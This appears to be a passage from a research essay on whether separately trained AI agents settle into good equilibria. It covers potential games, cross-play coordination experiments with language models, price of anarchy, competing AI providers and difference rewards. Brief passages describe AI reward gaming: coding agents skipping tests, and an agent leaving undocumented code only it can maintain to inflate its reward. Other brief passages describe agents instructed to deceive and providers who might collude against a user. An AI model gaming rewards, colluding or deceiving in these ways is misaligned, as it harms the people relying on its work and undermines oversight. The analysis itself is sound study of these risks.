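Both agents began at the Nash equilibrium, a quantity of 5 each, which implies θ = 0. In round 2, agent 1 cut its quantity to 4, implying θ₁ = 0.40, while agent 2 stayed at 5. By round 5, both had reached 3.75, the quantity that maximises their joint profit, implying θ = 1 for both. Cooperation broke down near the end, and the inferred θ fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in the final round. The results depended on the prompt. In the paper's second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium, while the prompt used for the cooperative results explained the benefits of cooperating and recommended a strategy.

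These fits give an estimate of α, though the paper doesn't calculate one. With two agents, the inferred game has an exact potential only if θ₁ − ν₁ = θ₂ − ν₂. Otherwise, if each quantity can vary over a range of width D,

α = |(θ₁ − ν₁) − (θ₂ − ν₂)| · D²/4.

With the round 2 values of 0.40 and 0, no penalty and D = 7.5, α is 5.6, or 10% of the largest available gain. In round 5, both agents' inferred reward is total profit, so κ and α are both zero. In the last round, κ is back to at least 28. If we take the fits literally, the agents had a common reward for part of the ten-round game but not at the end.

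The same data could also come from an agent that cares only about its own total profit. Such an agent might cooperate because it expects retaliation otherwise, and stop when no future rounds remain. The agent retaliated when the experimenters made its opponent raise its quantity sharply, and cooperated again when the opponent backed down. If so, the agent's reward never changed, and Yao and colleagues' θ describes its strategy. The relevant α would then be the one for the whole ten-round game, in which agents choose policies instead of quantities.

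In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate what an agent values from how it decides. Their model gives weights to an agent's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and environmental outcomes. It also estimates how far ahead the agent plans, how precisely it picks the better action, and how often it repeats itself or chooses at random. They gave language models 24 different persona descriptions, then had them play three games about shared resources and collective risk and take 15 standard preference tests. The test results did not consistently predict how the language models played. Parameters fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others, so the inferred weights appear to capture something stable, and the personas' broad priorities showed up in play. But the exact weights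 varied between games and between language models. A developer who estimates κ from preference tests could therefore be badly wrong, and even an estimate from play may not carry over to a new game.

The way a game is presented can also change a model's choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every penalty in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, and ran the game in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games and 400 decisions per setting. Scaling all penalties equally leaves an exact maximiser's choices unchanged. But GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large shifted in the opposite direction. Changing the language often reversed a model's behaviour. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. For any system that behaves this way, a κ measured in one language and on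 one scale does not apply to other languages or scales.

### Estimating α from choices

Noisy choices can reveal gains directly. If an agent chooses between two actions by logit response, the log-odds of its choice equal the difference in reward divided by the noise parameter τ. If vehicle 1 takes the autobahn 90% of the time when the other vehicle is on the beachfront, and 60% when the other is on the autobahn, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0.4. The other vehicle's choice therefore changes vehicle 1's gain from taking the autobahn by 1.8τ. If vehicle 2's figures are 80% and 60%, its gain changes by 1.0τ. The gains around the four-cycle sum to the difference between these changes, 0.8τ, and α is a quarter of that, 0.2τ.

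With 400 decisions by each vehicle, split evenly between the two cases, the 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.03τ to 0.38τ. The calculation also assumes that both vehicles have the same τ. If vehicle 2 is noisier, its true reaction could be as strong as vehicle 1's, in which case α would be zero. Choices between two actions cannot distinguish a noisier vehicle from one with a weaker reaction. Games with more actions can, because rescaling each agent's payoffs by a single factor will not usually make the payoff changes around every cycle sum to zero.

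For larger games, an evaluator could fit each system's rewards with a model like that of Abels and colleagues, then use the linear program of Candogan and colleagues to find the potential function and scaling that make α smallest relative to the gains at stake. If every fitted gain is within e of the true one, the estimate of α for any given scaling is also within e of its true value. But e is again a maximum over all joint actions, so the evaluator has the same problem as the developer with a reward model. One accurately measured four-cycle is enough to show that α is large on a given scale, but showing that α is small requires reliable estimates of the gains from every unilateral deviation the systems might make, including deviations from joint actions that no experiment has reached.

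## Whether separately trained systems learn in the way the theorems assume

The theorems about learning assume that the players learn while interacting. Each player keeps updating its policy in response to what the others currently do, so they reach their final joint policy together. Separately trained systems usually first interact after each developer has trained its own system.

Suppose two developers each build a delivery robot for the same narrow corridors. When two robots meet, each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they block each other. The rewards are identical, so κ and α are both zero and the common reward serves as Φ. Each developer trains its robot with copies of itself, and both training runs end at an exact equilibrium that maximizes Φ. Each run is equally likely to settle on left or right, so there is a 50% probability that the two developers' robots learn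 different conventions and block each other at every meeting. Either robot could then gain 1 by switching sides, which is as far from equilibrium as this game allows.

The theorems are still correct, but they concern a joint policy, and policies taken from different equilibria need not form an equilibrium when combined. The exception is two-player zero-sum games, where they always do. For example, two players who separately learned to play matching pennies 50–50 are at equilibrium from their first round together, even though α in that game is as large as the stakes. We therefore cannot tell from α whether separately trained policies will form an equilibrium.

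### Partners from different training runs

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting independently developed agents to cooperate the first time they meet. Researchers usually test it with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. In self-play, by contrast, an agent trains and plays with copies of itself or a fixed training partner.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, and two agents from separate runs agree one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers do best with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both can single out, but a learning rule that reliably finds the highest Φ will never choose it.

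Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game, such as levers or card colours, separately for each partner during training, so an agent can't rely on an arbitrary convention. They tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Without other-play, one agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

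| Game and training method | Score with its training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi, other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Hanabi, other-play and practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Three-player Hanabi, other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Overcooked, self-play | 163 | 59 |
| Overcooked, self-play from more varied starting states | 184 | 140 |

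The three-player result comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which proposes a method with a much smaller gap between the two scores. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, as a test. It found that self-play agents did very well with each other but significantly worse with a model of human play.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, attribute much of the gap in the original Overcooked to unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions. A partner with slightly different timing creates situations that an agent never met in training, and the agent then fails even though no convention is involved. Equilibrium theory permits this failure too, since a policy can be half of an equilibrium and still behave badly in states that its training partners never produce. The last two rows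 of the table show how much varied starting states helped in one kitchen. Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new kitchens in which players have to share hidden information, and varied starting states were not enough in those kitchens.

### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they might share conventions even if they were never trained together. The evidence for this is mixed.

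*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a small game in which both players always receive the same reward. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching on a light, which doesn't affect the score, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. "Light means cat" and "light means dog" are equally good conventions, so players who haven't agreed on one do best to remove the wall and score a certain 5. Most pairs of models scored well below that. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light naturally means cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally means dog.

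When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, apparently because it relied on a convention it did not have. Renaming the signals or translating the game into German also changed what several models did. Some agents used alphabetical order to choose a convention, which fails across languages because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

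A shared cue does sometimes help models coordinate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) had four language models play the battle of the sexes in all twelve ordered pairings, and eleven of these settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that the player in the first seat preferred. That outcome was also the first option in the list, so either the seat or the order of the options could explain the result. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) examined 8,511 conflicts, nearly all between agents that had chosen the same goal, and found that the ability to resolve them without talking depended strongly on the model.

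The newest and most encouraging result comes from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026). In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, they gave frontier models two hours to write a policy as a program, test it against itself and revise it. The instructions asked for a policy that would work with independently developed partners. On the six harder Overcooked kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored between 145 and 195 with their own training partners, but between −81 and 40 with partners from other runs. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218 with programs from other runs, close to their scores with themselves. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, including in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

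Hayler and colleagues had also told their agents to play well with unknown partners, so the instruction alone does not explain the improvement. Chirra and colleagues used stronger models and let them revise their programs repeatedly, and their ablation suggests that the repeated revision was essential. When they instead told the agents to maximise the self-play score, the more capable models scored higher in self-play, but the gap between self-play and cross-play scores grew. Greater capability therefore doesn't remove the problem if developers test each system mainly with copies of itself.

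Developers can instead write the convention down. With a written set of human Hanabi conventions, Fable's programs scored 20.25 with a bot that follows those conventions, compared with 14.87 without the written set. Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short shared text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the agents then consistently chose to remove the wall. Both methods can replace learning after deployment, but they require developers to agree on something in advance, which the hopeful argument was meant to make unnecessary.

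### Partners with partly different goals

Coordination is harder to judge when interests only partly overlap. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with 25 teams. The scenarios, run in the text-based simulator Concordia, included haggling over prices, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. The agents faced unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority of a group and sometimes as a lone visitor.

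The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, each scenario's theoretical minimum, to 1, its maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline. Scenarios that required coordination, negotiation or following conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models in late 2026. The scores also measure mutual gain, and a group can reach a stable outcome and still score badly.

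*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models alone and in pairs. Models that did well alone often did much worse when they had to collaborate. Letting the stronger model start before handing over to the weaker one closed much of the gap.

The third premise can be tested more directly by checking whether agents respond to their partners as the learning rules require. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied five production models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their savings with probability p. The sixth player can't reach the target if the other five always contribute nothing, and isn't needed if they always contribute 4. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did so. Several models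 could correctly say which strategy earns more at a given p, yet they barely changed their contributions when p changed.

The models in the *Cooperative-Override* experiments were more responsive. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with each other, but every pairing with an 8-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and its partner defected in response. So whether agents of the same general type best-respond depends on the model and the game.

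### Releases, fine-tuning and memory

Deployed systems do change after they meet, and each way of changing resembles one of the learning rules in the theorems.

A new model version resembles a best response to logged data, because the developer sees how the deployed system has performed, trains a successor and replaces the old version in one large step. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, simulated a similar process. Two language-model agents each wrote a program to play a repeated game, then rewrote it in each of ten rounds after reading the opponent's previous program. The agents did adapt to each other. Those with cooperative instructions mostly added countermeasures, while those told to deceive tried exploitation and feints but gained little. However, each agent was responding to a program that its opponent was about to replace. Companies also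 rarely see a rival's policy as a readable program and have to infer it from behaviour.

Real releases also serve thousands of purposes, so a new version is not necessarily an improvement in any particular game. In the game with the cat and the dog, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 had. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between models. Four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. The provider explained more of the variation than a model's size or generation. This suggests that much of a model's strategic behaviour comes from its developer's training methods rather than adaptation to other companies' agents.

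Online fine-tuning, in which a developer keeps adjusting a deployed system's weights on live rewards, comes closest to independent policy gradient. But it pools data from many encounters, while the theorems concern one game with a fixed set of players. If 60% of the robots that a delivery robot meets keep left and 40% keep right, fine-tuning teaches it to keep left, and it still blocks the other 40% unless it can tell the two groups apart. Etesami's bounds also require the system to keep exploring, which a company may not want in a live system because it means trying bad actions on purpose.

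Memory lets an agent adapt without changing its weights. An agent that keeps a record of its partners and responds to it uses something like fictitious play with a short history. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) let agents keep notes across five trials in the same environment, whose rules they had to discover. In a game about cleaning a shared river, almost every model improved from the first trial to the second, but the gain later faded for several of them. In a game about harvesting a shared orchard, every team eventually exhausted it. When five different models played together, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but could not prevent the orchard from being exhausted.

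Memory breaks the assumption that a policy depends only on the current state. An agent that remembers can punish and forgive, as Yao and colleagues' agents apparently did in the Cournot game, and this creates equilibria that don't exist among policies without memory. A new session may also erase the agent's memory, and learning then starts again from the same point.

Some systems react to each other without learning. A retailer's pricing system, for example, may follow one fixed rule for months. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 5% more than the first seller, perhaps because it has better reviews. Each rule is sensible against an ordinary competitor. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, in every round, so it doubles in 18 rounds. The theorems don't apply because neither seller checks whether its price change raised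 its profit.

Customers can also change the mix of systems by switching to whichever one earns more. Huynh, Pham and colleagues modelled this as imitation, which differs from best response because it rewards doing better than others. Suppose p = 0.9 and each of six players contributes 20 and keeps 20. If one of them instead contributes nothing, the pool misses its target. That player's expected payoff falls from 20 to 4, but the others' falls to 2, so an observer who copies the highest earner copies the player who contributed nothing. In simulations with a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

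### Environments that react to deployed policies

The theorems also assume that the rules of the game stay fixed while the players learn. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the rewards and the transitions between states depend on the policies the players have deployed. For example, an AI assistant might change its users' preferences, and so change what will please them later. Each deployed joint policy creates its own Markov potential game.

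A joint policy is a performatively stable equilibrium if no player can gain by a unilateral deviation while the environment stays as the current policies have made it. The paper proves that one exists if the environment responds in proportion to changes in policy, by at most ω_r for rewards and ω_p for transitions. It is then also an approximate Nash equilibrium when we count the environment's reaction to the deviation, with an error of

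δ = (1/(1 − γ)) · (ω_r + γ · ω_p · √S/(1 − γ)),

where S is the number of states. (By the paper's own lemma, the error also scales with the size of the deviation, so the true tolerance may be somewhat larger.) With ten states and both sensitivities at 0.001, δ is about 0.3 when γ = 0.9, compared with long-run values of up to 10. When γ = 0.99, it is about 31, compared with values of up to 100.

Independent policy gradient still works approximately, but its bound contains an error term proportional to √δ that more training does not remove. For natural policy gradient, the corresponding error vanishes in the long run. In an experiment on keeping a safe distance, the policies reached a region of stable outcomes, but they seemed to oscillate inside it when the environment reacted strongly.

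### Players that come and go

The game also changes whenever an agent enters or leaves. In congestion games this is less disruptive than one might expect. Rosenthal's potential is the sum of the rewards the players would have received on arrival if they had joined one at a time, so an entrant raises Φ by its own reward, and a player that leaves lowers Φ by the reward it was getting. If one of the two vehicles on the autobahn leaves, Φ falls from 9 to 6. A new vehicle that starts on the beachfront road raises Φ to 8, then gains 1 by moving to the autobahn, which brings Φ back to 9.

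In the long run, the total gain from improving moves therefore cannot exceed the total difference between what departing players were getting and what entrants start with. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and players move one at a time, each replacement leads, on average, to improving moves whose gains total at most 1, so instability stays in proportion to turnover.

Other games are more fragile. In the collective-risk game, six players who each contribute exactly their fair share only just reach the 120 units they need. Huynh, Pham and colleagues found that replacing one of them with a model that stops contributing in the last round often made the whole group fail, while groups that contributed more than their share could still reach the target.

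### One update that changes many agents

If many agents run on the same base model, an update to that model changes all of them at once, even when they serve rival principals. Such a change is not a unilateral deviation, so the theory of potential games does not cover it.

Suppose that, in the earlier case of 60 agents on machine A and 40 on machine B, each agent gets 100 minus the number of agents on its machine, and the 60 on A all run on the same model. The model's developer tries an update on one agent, which moves to B and gets 59 instead of 40. The pilot looks like a success, so the developer updates the other 59, and they move to B too. Now all 100 agents are on B and get nothing. The pilot correctly measured the effect of a unilateral deviation, where one agent moves and the rest stay put, but the release moved 59 agents at once.

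A joint change can also help every player while Φ falls, so Φ does not reliably predict which joint changes benefit the players. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two defectors get 1 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defector gets 5. If an update switches both players from defection to cooperation, each gains 2. But the change in Φ is the sum of the players' gains if they switched one after the other, which are −1 for the first and −2 for the second. Φ therefore falls by 3.

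One fix is to treat each developer as a single player that receives the total reward of its agents. The game between developers then has an exact potential if crowding is linear, as in the machine example. If crowding is not linear, developers with different numbers of agents generally respond to each other with different strengths, so the game has no exact potential. The fix also assumes that a developer cares about the sum of its customers' rewards, even when those customers compete.

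Agents may themselves take into account how similar they are to each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told each agent what percentage of its decision-making it shared with its opponent, and found that this information can lead agents to cooperate. Nash equilibrium assumes that each agent compares its options while holding the other's action fixed, so it is the wrong prediction for an agent that expects its copy to do whatever it does.

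A common origin doesn't guarantee coordination either. Hayler and colleagues cite a July 2024 video of two deployed Waymo driverless cars that failed to coordinate with each other. Two similar systems that meet in a symmetric situation still need a way to decide which one goes first.

### Repeated releases as slow best response

Defenders of the hopeful argument can reply that systems interact repeatedly, across many versions. If each developer retrains on data from encounters with the others' current systems, the sequence of releases may approximate a slow form of best response.

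This works very well for the two delivery robots. If one developer retrains its robot while the other's stays the same, the robots agree after a single release. If both developers retrain on the same schedule, the robots can still reach agreement as long as they don't always switch together. When each robot independently switches with probability 1/2 after a clash, there is a 50% chance that exactly one does, so they agree after two rounds of releases on average.

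Sahitaj and colleagues offer some theoretical support by proving that when agents are repeatedly retrained, each optimising separately against the environment that the last deployment produced, they converge to an approximately stable joint policy. But the proof requires a strong penalty that keeps updates moderate, an environment that responds only weakly to the agents' policies, and agents whose actions do not affect the next state, so it does not cover the agents on the computing cluster.

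Outside such special cases, the best available guarantee covers players who take turns and change strategy only when they gain more than 2α by doing so. To use it, developers would have to release new versions one at a time and wait for the effects of each to show. Each release would have to improve the system's reward in this game, against the current versions of the others, by more than 2α. A developer whose model runs many of the agents would have to evaluate the change for all of them together.

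Convergence could also be slow. For five agents with α = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit was about 500 moves, which would take 25 years if five developers each released four versions a year. Play may well settle much sooner, since the limit covers the worst case, but the game would have to stay nearly the same until then. Each release is guaranteed to raise Φ by only a little more than 0.01, so any change in rewards, users or capabilities that lowers Φ by that much between releases can cancel the guaranteed gain from a release.

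## What a stable outcome is worth, and rewards designed for a good one

The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that if separately trained systems settle into an equilibrium, that equilibrium is worth having. A potential function gives no reason to believe this, because Φ omits how a player's change of behaviour affects everyone else.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects.

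| Outcome | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Φ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Φ rises by the same amounts, so this is an exact potential game and α is zero. Players who improve one at a time reach mutual defection within two moves and stay there, since it is the only equilibrium. Mutual defection also has the lowest total reward in the game, because each defection takes more from the other player than the defector gains. The first player to defect gains 2 and lowers the other's reward by 3, and the second gains 1 and lowers the other's reward by 4.

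When only one player defects, the two rewards are 5 apart, so κ is 2.5, half the range of rewards. A game can therefore be perfectly stable even when its players' rewards conflict severely, and reducing α further could not help these players.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose at equilibrium. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) defines it as the welfare at the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare, so 100% means nothing is lost. Papers that count costs usually invert the ratio. If welfare is the total reward, the price of anarchy is 2/6, or 33%, in the prisoner's dilemma and 6/8, or 75%, for the two identical vehicles.

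Some potential games have good guarantees of this kind. If traffic delays grow linearly with use and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. But new options can make an equilibrium worse. In a standard example of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers each take 65 minutes to cross a network. When an almost instant link opens in the middle, everyone takes 80 minutes at the new equilibrium. A driver who went back to an old route alone would take 85 minutes.

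If a game has several equilibria, it also matters which one the players reach. Suppose two teams' coding agents each choose between maintaining a shared test pipeline and using private scripts. An agent that maintains the pipeline gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while an agent that uses scripts always gets 3. The game has an equilibrium where both maintain the pipeline, with a total reward of 8, and another where both use scripts, with a total of 6. Φ is 0 at the pipeline equilibrium and 2 at the scripts equilibrium, because an agent loses 1 by abandoning the pipeline alone but 3 by abandoning its scripts alone. Logit response with τ = 1 therefore spends 81% of its time at the worse equilibrium.

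The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst, and is 100% here. *An H(n/2) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014) also discusses a measure that considers only the equilibria where the potential Φ is optimal, which is 75% here. That measure is the relevant one for learning rules that search for the highest Φ.

### What closeness to a shared goal guarantees

Now suppose that the principals share a goal r and that every system's reward is within κ of it. The average reward W is then also within κ of r. If a* maximises r, then for any other joint action b,

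W(a*) ≥ r(a*) − κ ≥ r(b) − κ ≥ W(b) − 2κ.

So a* comes within 2κ of the best average reward. It is also a 2κ-Nash equilibrium, by the argument used to bound α. A nearly stable and nearly optimal outcome therefore exists for any number of systems.

The systems are not guaranteed to reach the best outcome. Two robots might each get a reward of 1 if both keep left, 0.01 if both keep right and 0 if they block each other. Their rewards are identical, so κ is zero, yet both keeping right is an equilibrium worth 1% of the best outcome. With many systems, small errors in the rewards can make a bad outcome the only equilibrium, as with the 100 coding agents that all skipped their tests when κ was 0.01.

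An approximate equilibrium guarantees even less. If those agents' rewards had no errors, each reward would be exactly the share of agents that run the tests, and the only equilibrium would be for all of them to run the tests. But when none of them do, an agent that starts testing alone gains just 0.01, so the worst possible outcome is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. Similarly, Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every exact equilibrium gives all players their ideal reward, but welfare can drop almost to the minimum if each player falls short of its best response by a tiny fraction.

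### Measuring control and cooperation

Since neither α nor κ measures welfare, it makes sense to look for conditions that do. Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, for what they call delegation games, in which each principal delegates to one agent:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after putting both on a common scale.
- Individual capability is 1 minus the share of its attainable reward that an agent misses, given what the others do.
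- Collective alignment (CA) compares the agents' preferences with the preferences of a hypothetical agent that cares about total welfare.
- Collective capability (CC) is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents close by cooperating.

Their main theorem bounds the principals' welfare regret, which is the difference between the best average reward the principals could get and the one they do get. In outline,

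regret ≤ loss from misaligned agents + r*·[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

Here w* is the agents' best average reward, w₀ is their average at the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest average their incompetence could lead to. The factor r* converts agents' rewards into principals' rewards, and R is a remainder that is zero if the same conversion works for every pair.

For two competent vehicles whose rewards match their passengers', w* is 4 and w₀ is 3, so the bound is 1 − CC. Without cooperation, the bound is 1 per passenger, which is exactly what each passenger loses when the vehicles share the autobahn. Each passenger's ideal reward is 6, but only one vehicle can have the autobahn to itself, so even perfect cooperation leaves the average 2 below the ideal. The paper attributes this gap to imperfect collective alignment.

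Collective alignment captures conflict that α misses. The table uses the scaling from the paper's experiments.

| Game | α | Smallest κ | Collective alignment | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 33% |
| Shared pipeline or private scripts | 0 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 75% |
| Two identical vehicles | 0 | 2 | 0.35 | 75% |
| Coordination, with rewards of 1 and 10 for a match | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 50% |

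The players in the last game have the same goal on different scales, so the game has perfect collective alignment and a large α. Every pure equilibrium is optimal, but the price of anarchy is 50% because the game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise 50–50.

Even perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability do not guarantee the highest total for the principals. Suppose one principal has ten times as much at stake as another, but both developers scale their agents' rewards from 0 to 1. Agents that maximise the sum of their rewards will give the two principals equal weight. The theorem guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

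In simulations with random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability when games were small. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data. To measure capability, an evaluator must know what the agents could have achieved, which requires watching them act both separately and together.

### Competition between misaligned providers

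Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, propose a condition that doesn't require any single system to be well aligned. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and several AI providers have relevant information. Each provider has its own utility Uᵢ, which depends on the user's action and the state. The condition is that some weighted average of these utilities is close to the user's utility u:

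| w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u | ≤ ε for every action and state,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and c is any constant.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each system's utility is the doctor's plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and minus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. Each system's utility is then 0.3 away from the doctor's, but the two biases cancel when averaged, so ε is zero.

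In the simplest version of the game, every provider commits to a way of answering, and the user picks the one provider whose answers lead to the best decisions. The user's loss at any equilibrium, compared with using a perfectly aligned provider, is at most 2ε. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the loss were larger. Any provider could switch to the answers that a perfectly aligned provider would give, and the user would then choose it.
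2. The user's decisions after such a switch would be the same whichever provider made it.
3. At equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so every provider likes the current decisions at least as much as those decisions. The weighted average of their utilities must therefore be at least as high now as it would be after the switch.
4. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant, both before and after the switch. The user can therefore be at most 2ε worse off now, which contradicts the supposition.

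The second step fails when agents act for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, average welfare equals the average of the two players' rewards, so ε is zero, yet the only equilibrium gives each player 1 when both could have had 3. Neither player can bring about mutual cooperation alone, whereas any one provider can give the user honest answers. The theorem therefore covers AI advisers that compete over a user's decision, but not agents that compete for a cluster.

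Collina and colleagues also study a user who consults all the providers. The same bound holds if a perfectly aligned provider could have led the user to the best action. The bound has further error terms if the user sometimes chooses badly.

The condition could hold because the providers' interests cancel out, as in the doctor's case, or because each provider tries to match the user's utility but makes random errors. The second case may need many providers. With ten actions, ten states and ε = 0.05, the paper's formula gives about 1,660 providers with independent errors as the number needed to be 95% sure that a simple average is close enough. Errors that all providers share, perhaps because they train on similar data, do not average out.

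Fitting the weights to the user reduces the number of providers needed. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under a baseline prompt that stood in for the user, and again under 100 rewordings that stood in for misaligned AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single set. With average human film ratings in place of the baseline prompt, the reduction was 71–75%, although a simple average did worse than the best single set. On opinion polls, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people better than any single model did.

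These experiments measure average error, but the condition limits the largest error. A low average doesn't rule out a large error, which is the same gap that reward models leave for κ. The proof needs the condition only at outcomes that could arise at equilibrium or under honest answers, which narrows the gap. The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the predicted bound, sometimes equalled it, and usually rose significantly when a second provider entered.

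The theory assumes that providers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user interprets their answers correctly. A Nash equilibrium also rules out only profitable unilateral deviations, so the theorem doesn't protect a user from providers who collude.

### Making the shared goal the potential

A designer who can choose the rewards does not have to hope that a good potential exists. Let G(a) be the objective that the designer wants to maximise, and let cᵢ be a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

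Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Agent i's own action doesn't affect the second term, so that term is nonstrategic and G is an exact potential. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states the general result for G minus any function of the other agents' moves.

For the two vehicles, let G be the total reward and the default be staying at home. With vehicle 2 on the autobahn, vehicle 1's difference reward is 6 − 6 = 0 for joining it and 8 − 6 = 2 for taking the beachfront road. Vehicle 1 now prefers the beachfront road, because its reward for joining the autobahn subtracts the 3 that vehicle 2 would lose if they shared it. The only pure equilibria have one vehicle on each road, with a total reward of 8.

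Rewarding every agent with G itself would also make G the potential, but agents would learn more slowly. Suppose 100 agents make independent and equally variable contributions to G. The other 99 then add about ten times as much variation to an agent's reward as its own contribution does. The difference reward removes that variation, an advantage that *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls learnability. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) adds that in a large network, rewarding each router with the network's total performance requires sending every router the full figures at every step.

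Neither reward solves equilibrium selection. The best joint action is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 100%. But lower peaks of G are also equilibria, so the robots that both keep right for 0.01 would still do so under either reward.

The designer must also be able to calculate what would have happened without each agent. Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, calculate this directly when the reward function is known and otherwise train a network to estimate that function. For language-model agents, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the calculation requires rerunning the environment or having a model of it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a two-agent team's result with the result without one of the agents. This method often improved the team's mathematical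 reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

Removing an agent can also produce a misleading comparison. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a reward of this kind for agents that pass regional findings to another agent, which writes the report. When one set of findings is missing, the writing agent receives an unfamiliar input, and the score partly reflects how well it handles that input. A poor baseline like this makes learning noisier but doesn't change the incentives, as long as the agent being rewarded can't influence the baseline.

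In a task with many steps, the designer might compute the difference in G with and without an agent at each step, starting from the current state. The agent can then often raise its reward by creating states in which the others do badly without it. For example, a coding agent could leave undocumented code that only it can maintain. With this per-step reward, G is no longer an exact potential for the whole game. To make it one again, the designer has to compare whole runs with and without the agent from the same starting state.

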